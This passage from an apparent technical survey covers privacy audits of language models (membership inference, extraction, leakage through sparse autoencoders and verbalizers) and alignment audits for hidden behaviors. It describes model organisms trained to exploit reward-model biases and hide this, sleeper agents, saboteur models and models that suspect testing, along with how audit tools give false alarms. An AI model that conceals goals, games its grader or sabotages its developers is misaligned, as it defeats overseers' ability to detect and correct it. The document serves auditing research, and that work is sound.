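A test that identifies 1% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members gives an estimate of about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ if $\delta$ is negligible. In an example with image classifiers, the full version of LiRA gave 2.37 and the version that needs less compute gave 1.11, so the estimate depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the model. According to the paper, the final figure is also the highest upper confidence limit across many thresholds, so it should not be read as a guaranteed lower limit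 like the one from Steinke and colleagues' method.

To test extraction, Melis and colleagues prompted Pythia 12B with the first 50 tokens of 10,000 Enron emails. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 4.9% of the emails, or 6.45% if small differences were allowed. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens, each attempt had more than a 50% chance of reproducing the ending for 1.4% of the emails, and more than a 1% chance for 6.8%. The paper gives no comparable figures for unseen emails, so some of these endings may have been predictable without memorization.

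The auditor should choose the deciding test before running any tests. Running five independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate each and reporting any positive result would give a false alarm 23% of the time when there is nothing to find. The right test depends on the privacy concern. If the concern is that strangers could obtain a phone number, the deciding test is whether they can recover it. If the training data came from an addiction clinic, the deciding test is whether they can tell that a person's record was included, because membership alone would reveal something private.

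### Personal data in the tool

The target model's differential privacy guarantee covers anything computed from the trained model alone, including a tool fitted only on public text. Fitting a tool on the private records uses those records a second time. The guarantee doesn't cover that second use, so it needs its own protection.

When a user asks a developer to erase their data, the developer has to check the analysis tools and stored activations as well as the model. A verbalizer fitted on user records may output them even when given no activations. A probe can store the labels of particular people. An SAE may have a datapoint feature for a record, and SAEs often come with a list of the passages that activate each feature most, which could include the record word for word. Data attribution may require an index with an entry for every training document. Stored activations are sensitive because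 they can reveal the input text.

Explanations can also leak the target's own training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) found that gradient-based explanations help an attacker identify training examples. One clue is how much the explanation's values vary across input features. *SoK* (2023), a survey of privacy, fairness and interpretability, describes how an attacker can reconstruct part of the training set by requesting many explanations that return influential training examples.

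Leakage can pass from one model to another through generated text. Mitchell and colleagues had their fine-tuned model write 100,000 artificial emails and trained a second model on them. The second model could often distinguish the planted canaries from held-out ones, and it could complete some of the planted ones. The paper's text mentions only the artificial emails as training data for the second model, but its pseudocode also lists the planted canaries. If the canaries were included, the second model could have memorized them directly. The pseudocode is probably mistaken, because the second model revealed much less about the canaries than the first.

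A developer can audit the target and the tool together by flipping two coins for each canary, one to decide whether it goes into the target's training data and one to decide whether it goes into the tool's fitting data. With 2,000 canaries, about 500 would fall into each of the four combinations described earlier. The developer could then measure the tool's own leakage by comparing its scores on canaries that were only in the fitting data with its scores on canaries that were in neither dataset. This requires only one training run for the target and one for the tool.

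### From evidence to a written finding

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails and fits an SAE to the model's activations on a similar set of emails. An auditor finds a feature that fires only on one customer's record, which appears 40 times in the SAE's fitting data. The company has published the SAE with examples for each feature, and the record is among the examples for this one. Nobody knows whether the record was in the model's training data. The results below are invented.

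| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt the model with the record's opening | Probability of the correct phone number is 0.00000002 |
| Rank the number among 10 million alternatives | Exposure is 1.7 |
| Compare with models trained with and without the record | Result is 1.6 times as likely if the model trained on it |
| Refit the SAE five times with the record | Feature returns four times |
| Refit the SAE five times without the record | Feature never returns |

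The model would have about a 0.2% chance of producing the number in 100,000 attempts. The number's exposure is close to the median for numbers the model has never seen. The membership result would raise an initial 50% probability of membership to only 62%. If the record made no difference to the SAE, there would be about a 2% chance that all four refits that returned the number were among the five that included the record.

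The feature therefore probably depends on the SAE's fitting data. But the refits don't rule out memorization, because some tools can detect a memorized item only after being fitted on it. It would help to fit the SAE to the base model, which did not train on the customer emails, with the record included in the fitting data. If the feature appeared there just as often, its presence in the fine-tuned model would be no evidence that the model had memorized the record.

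The auditor could write:

> The published examples for the sparse autoencoder contain this customer's record, including the phone number. The feature that led us to the record probably depends on the autoencoder's fitting data. We did not recover the number from the model, and our membership test was inconclusive. We therefore have no good evidence that the model memorized the record, but we cannot rule it out. The company should withdraw the autoencoder and its examples, and refit the autoencoder without the record. It should also test how often our methods detect similar records planted in a copy of the model.

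The last recommendation would show how strongly the failed extraction counts against memorization. Failure to extract the real record would be strong evidence if the same tests detected 95 of 100 planted records, but very weak evidence if they detected only 5.

If the audit wrongly attributes the leak to the model, the company could pay for retraining while the record stays in the published examples. If it wrongly rules the model out, the phone number could remain available to anyone who finds the right prompt. Suppose a leak would cause $1 million in harm, retraining the model would cost $200,000 and refitting the SAE would cost $2,000. If each remedy would fully prevent the leak it targets, retraining is worthwhile when the chance of a leak from the model is above 20%, and refitting is worthwhile when the chance of a leak from the SAE is above 0.2%. The company should therefore refit the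 SAE on much weaker evidence than it would need to retrain the model.

### Legal claims about copying

Copyright disputes also depend on where a text is stored. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that if the law treats a model as containing a copy of a book, distributing the model could infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the text, unless an exception such as fair use applies. A German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics. A British court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. As of August 2026, no American court had decided the question.

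Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these disputes, but had no clients as of July 2026.) Under that standard, the many memorized passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that are impractical to extract would probably not count as copies.

Neither a high score on a memorization test nor a recitation prompted by a trained vector settles whether a model contains a copy in the legal sense. If the text is in the vector, or in an SAE's published examples, whoever made or distributed that file may be the one who copied it.

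## Reaching a verdict in an audit for hidden behaviors

In an audit for hidden behaviors, investigators try to find out whether a model has learned goals or habits that it does not disclose. Privacy auditors often start with a document they suspect the model has memorized, but these investigators rarely do. An analysis tool may therefore supply both the first suspicion and most of the evidence. If that evidence comes from material the tool itself has memorized, investigators can wrongly conclude that the model has a hidden behavior.

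### A model trained to exploit its grader

The clearest example is the grader-exploiting model, which Marks and colleagues created in 2025 as a model organism, meaning a model trained to have a known hidden behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden goal is to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training.

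The developers first pretrained the model on a corpus that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study supposedly cataloged 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to visit a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. An auditor can discover the chocolate preference just by asking for recipes. To win the auditing game, the auditor must also discover that the model has learned that its odd behaviors exploit errors in reward models.

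*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, describes automated investigators that played this game. A single agent won 13% of the time under conditions the researchers call realistic, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers developed the agents on this game, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other games.

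The SAE comparison described earlier, in which agents could succeed only with the SAE fitted on the synthetic documents, comes from the same project.

### An SAE as a search engine

An SAE fitted on the documents could lead an agent to the right answer without revealing what the model had learned. Suppose the agent asks for a recipe and gets one with chocolate. It looks up which SAE features are active on the recipe and finds that one also fires on a passage about reward models preferring chocolate. The agent reads the passage and reports the Oxford study as the cause. This only requires the model's activations to represent the recipe and the passage as related, which might be true of any competent model.

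The agent's report would be correct, because the documents were in the model's training data. But if only the SAE had been fitted on them, the agent could follow the same steps and wrongly accuse the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE is essentially a complicated semantic search tool, which retrieves text by meaning.

In their own experiments, agents that could search only the pretraining corpus often queried "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Adding a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer trained by reconstructing activations, did not help these agents further. An auditor who has the documents should therefore compare an SAE with direct search before concluding that the SAE reveals anything about the model.

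The SAE experiments fill only half of the two-by-two design:

| SAE's fitting data | Grader-exploiting model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| With the synthetic documents | Agents can succeed | Apparently untested |
| Without them | Agents fail | Apparently untested |

The results in the middle column could come from an SAE that merely retrieves the documents, or from one that detects the model's real knowledge but needs the documents to learn the right features. Using the first SAE recipe on a clean model would help separate these explanations, but no published audit seems to have done this.

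In the sleeper-agent study described earlier, fitting an SAE on the sleeper agent's data produced suspicious-looking features even when the model was an ordinary one. But some SAE features do seem to depend on the model's training. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* studies Anthropic's open replication of the grader-exploiting model, comparing the model's SAE features on responses that conceal the behavior with those on responses that confess it. The differences reflect both patterns that training introduced and existing language patterns that it amplified.

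A follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, studies four of these features in the base model and after each of three training stages. Earlier analysis had found one of the four absent in the base model. The follow-up is close to a clean-model control because the response texts stay the same while the model changes. However, a difference in a feature's activity does not show how often an investigator would wrongly accuse the base model.

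Researchers could also test for retrieval with a decoy. They would invent a 53rd preference, write documents describing it in the same style as the others, and add those documents only to the SAE's fitting data. If agents attributed this preference to the model, they would be getting it from the SAE.

### An audit without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting both an NLA and a new SAE on generic text at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the published auditing game. An investigator that had memorized the game could have named the Oxford study without help from any tool.

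Claude Opus 4.6 graded the investigators' reports. A report won if it established that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this in any of several ways, such as:

- naming the Oxford study
- finding training data that described the biases
- presenting evidence from the model's internals that it classed its own behavior as reward-model bias

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added credit for the last kind of evidence because the earlier grading rule had undervalued it. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rule until the grader's results agreed with theirs. They then used that rule, unchanged, for all the runs.

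Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, investigators with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Investigators without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator asked for a recipe and then found an NLA description that called the chocolate an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar.

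The generic SAE did not reliably help, with or without access to the training data. It had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but investigators did not find one for reward-model bias itself. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits investigators found, but they did help connect a habit to its cause, which the grading rule rewarded.

These results show that investigators can sometimes succeed without a tool fitted on the documents. But the NLA may still contain memorized content from the documents, because it started as a copy of the model under audit.

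### Knowing about a bias and thinking about it

How much the source matters depends on the claim. If the auditor claims only that the model knows about the study, the NLA's inherited memory is legitimate evidence, because the NLA's training text did not include the documents and its knowledge of the study must have come from the model it was copied from. But if the auditor claims that the model was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate, the source matters a great deal, because the verbalizer may have supplied that explanation from its own weights.

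Some evidence suggests that the descriptions depended on the activations. References to reward-model bias appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer did not refer to reward-model bias, although they often referred to specific habits. A verbalizer that only reproduced memorized content would probably not depend so much on the token and layer.

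Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that results depend on which layer the activations come from. They trained NLAs on an ordinary Qwen model and applied them to copies fine-tuned to keep a word secret. For six of the words, activations from an early layer revealed the secret more reliably than those from layer 24, even though the NLA had been trained on layer 24.

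Neither result rules out a mixed explanation. The activation might encode only that the model is about to answer as an assistant, which might be enough for the verbalizer to recall the study. Two swaps would help separate the explanations. One uses an NLA that started from a clean model to describe the grader-exploiting model's activations, and the other uses the existing NLA on a clean model's activations.

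| NLA started from | Activations come from | Content comes from the activations | Content comes from the NLA's weights | Activations cue the NLA's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader-exploiting model | Grader-exploiting model | Mentions the bias | Mentions the bias | Mentions the bias |
| Clean model | Grader-exploiting model | Mentions the bias | No mention | No mention |
| Grader-exploiting model | Clean model | No mention | Mentions the bias | Depends on the cue |

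If only the grader-exploiting model represents the cue, the last entry would be "no mention", but if the cue is just the start of a reply, a clean model could trigger the memory too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe neither swap in their account of the benchmark. The second should take little work, because they already applied their NLA to nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" They could run the same prompts through ordinary Haiku 3.5 and give its activations to the same NLA. They report that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully.

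### Clean NLAs on fine-tuned models

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the first swap on simpler model organisms in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took NLAs trained on four ordinary models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned copies, each of which had learned to hint at one word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without saying it. The table shows how often an NLA's description named the copy's own word or either of the other two, on the parts of the prompts that were identical for all three copies of a model.

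| Original model | Own word (%) | Either other word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5 | 0.3 |

The NLA and the text were the same for all three copies, so the differences must come from fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that a clean NLA can detect some of what a model learned in fine-tuning. But an NLA can already produce the word "moon", while a clean NLA has never been trained on the invented Oxford study. If it failed to name the study, it might still describe the general idea of exploiting a grader.

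*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 secret words per model instead of three. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned copy's and had an NLA describe the difference. For most copies, the NLA named the right word much more often than it named that word for the other copies. But it named "book" frequently for all of them, and the pattern for "song" was nearly the same. An auditor who examined only the "book" copy would have mistaken the NLA's tendency to produce that word for a finding about the model.

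The researchers then trained NLAs to name the secret words of six copies and tested the NLAs on copies with other words. On seven held-out Qwen copies, they named the right word 35.8% of the time on average, up from 9.2% before the training, while false mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%. The tool had therefore learned more than the secret words used in its training. On Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the gain came mostly from copies whose words the original NLA already sometimes named.

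A clean NLA can also fail because fine-tuning has changed the model too much. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well the original NLAs reconstructed the activations of fine-tuned models. Reconstruction held up for most lightly fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models but got clearly worse for the fine-tuned Llama models. For a Qwen model trained on trillions of tokens of mostly code, it was too poor for the NLA to be usable. The auditor should check reconstruction before treating a clean NLA's failure to mention a behavior as evidence that the behavior is absent.

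Outsiders could now try the first swap on a version of the main case, because there is a public NLA for Llama 3.3 70B and the open replication of the grader-exploiting model is a fine-tuned version of the same Llama. The other swap would require training a new NLA from the replication and applying it to ordinary Llama. No one seems to have published a run in which an NLA that started from a trained organism described a clean model.

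### A finding that the training data confirmed

A case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an auditor can use an NLA without determining what the NLA has memorized. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

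The researchers counted the languages named in NLA descriptions along each conversation. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, well before the model began to use it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

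These descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

The NLA could have had the same problem as the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs for Claude models typically start from versions that have already had some fine-tuning, which may have included the faulty examples. But anyone with access to the training data can inspect the examples without the NLA, and finding them makes the explanation much more credible. To establish that they caused the behavior, the developer would still need to remove them, retrain the model and check whether the switching stops.

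The SAE audit also led investigators to real training documents, but the SAE had been fitted on those documents. In the language case, researchers used a description of the model's behavior to predict what the faulty data would look like before they found it. A specific prediction that the data later confirm is better evidence than a passage retrieved from the data the tool was fitted on.

### When a crosscoder makes an old concept look new

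Auditors can also use a crosscoder, which learns a shared set of features for two models, to compare a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. A feature that contributes only to the fine-tuned model looks like something fine-tuning introduced, but the concept may already have been in both models. Minder and colleagues reported this artifact in 2025.

The usual sparsity penalty can cause this error. Each feature $j$ has a strength $f_j$ and two vectors, $d_j^A$ for the original model and $d_j^B$ for the fine-tuned one. The penalty is

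$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert\big)$$

Suppose a concept always has strength $s_A$ in the original model and $s_B$ in the fine-tuned one. If a single feature represents the concept, the crosscoder chooses its contributions $c_A$ and $c_B$ to minimize

$$(s_A - c_A)^2 + (s_B - c_B)^2 + \lambda(c_A + c_B)$$

The best contribution for each model is $c = \max(0,\, s - \lambda/2)$. If $\lambda = 1$, $s_A = 0.4$ and $s_B = 2$, the contribution is 0 for the original model and 1.5 for the fine-tuned model. The feature therefore appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model, although the original model has the same concept at a fifth of the strength.

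The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept into two features, one for each model, because the total penalty is the same as for one shared feature with the same strengths and vectors. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another.

One remedy is to limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their total strength. In the example, a shared feature could then keep its contributions of 0.4 and 2, and splitting it would use two of the permitted features instead of one. The auditor can also test a suspicious feature by measuring how strongly its direction appears in the original model's activations when the feature is active. If the original model already has the concept, fine-tuning may have strengthened it but did not introduce it.

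A feature can be truly specific to the fine-tuned model without being a hidden behavior, so the auditor still needs to compare that model with one fine-tuned on similar but harmless data.

### How often audits accuse innocent models

A tool's false-alarm rate is hard to find in published benchmarks. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 fine-tuned Llama models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Investigators that could only chat with the models succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which generated many different prompts for the model, raised this above 50%. Interpretability tools helped mainly on easier targets.

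Sheshadri and colleagues compared each model's behavior with that of ordinary Llama, but their summary of the benchmark reports no audit of ordinary Llama. They do mention that some tools suggested misalignment where there was none, which could mislead investigators. The success rates do not show how often this happened, because an investigator could submit up to ten guesses and win if any one was right. The investigators did not have the list of 14 behaviors, but one that did could win 71% of the time by always naming the same ten, without examining a model.

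*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* extends the benchmark to NLAs. It covers 84 models, including some that were not trained against confessing, and apparently uses one NLA for all of them. The classifier that judged the descriptions was given the list of possible behaviors, which would make guessing easier than in a real audit. This study does not report a test on ordinary Llama either.

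*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) did include clean models. A human working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, so finding them was easier than finding a hidden goal. Two correct results on benign models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Even if the true rate were 77%, both models would go unflagged about 5% of the time. An auditor would need to test 59 independent clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

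As with membership tests, false alarms matter more when the target is rare. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden goal, and an audit flags 13% of those models but also 1% of clean ones. Only about 12% of the flagged models would have a hidden goal. A model that passed the audit would still have about a 0.9% chance of having one, barely below the original 1%. If the auditor ran ten independent investigations and flagged a model when any of them was positive, the detection rate would rise to 75%, but the false-alarm rate would rise to almost 10%.

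Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated a noise floor for a different use of NLAs, detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated this suspicion. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion.

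The flagged rate also changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or artificially strengthened the model's representation of being tested. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the NLA may be responding to something else that changed in these experiments, such as the artificial style of the prompts. A low rate on ordinary conversations would not reveal this error, so the clean cases also need to resemble the suspicious ones.

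### What the audit report should state

Readers of an audit report need to know where the tool's information could have come from and how often the tool is wrong. The table covers both points for the NLA audit of the grader-exploiting model.

| Subject | What to state | In the NLA audit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every dataset used to fit the tool, and whether it contained the suspected documents or near copies | Generic text without the synthetic documents |
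| Initialization | The model from which the tool started, and what that model had trained on | The model under audit, which had trained on the documents |
| False-alarm rate | How often the complete procedure accuses matched clean models, with the number of models and runs | No rate reported for a clean model |

The clean model should have the same base as the audited model and similar fine-tuning, but lack the suspected behavior. The auditor should use the same prompts, tool, number of attempts and grading rule on both models. Changing any of these after seeing the results could lower the apparent false-alarm rate without making the audit more reliable. Repeated runs on one clean model show how much the investigators vary, but they cannot replace tests on different clean models.

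The report should also state how long the tool was trained and which layer it used. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures of NLA performance improved early in training, but some later declined while reconstruction kept improving. In the NLA audit, mentions of reward-model bias spiked about halfway through training, and the researchers could not explain why. An auditor who tried several layers and training lengths should report all of them, because choosing the one with the most incriminating descriptions would produce more false alarms.

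Finally, the auditor should report what an investigator finds without the tool. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation-reading tools helped agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. In such a case, a correct prediction would not be evidence that the tool revealed anything hidden in the model.
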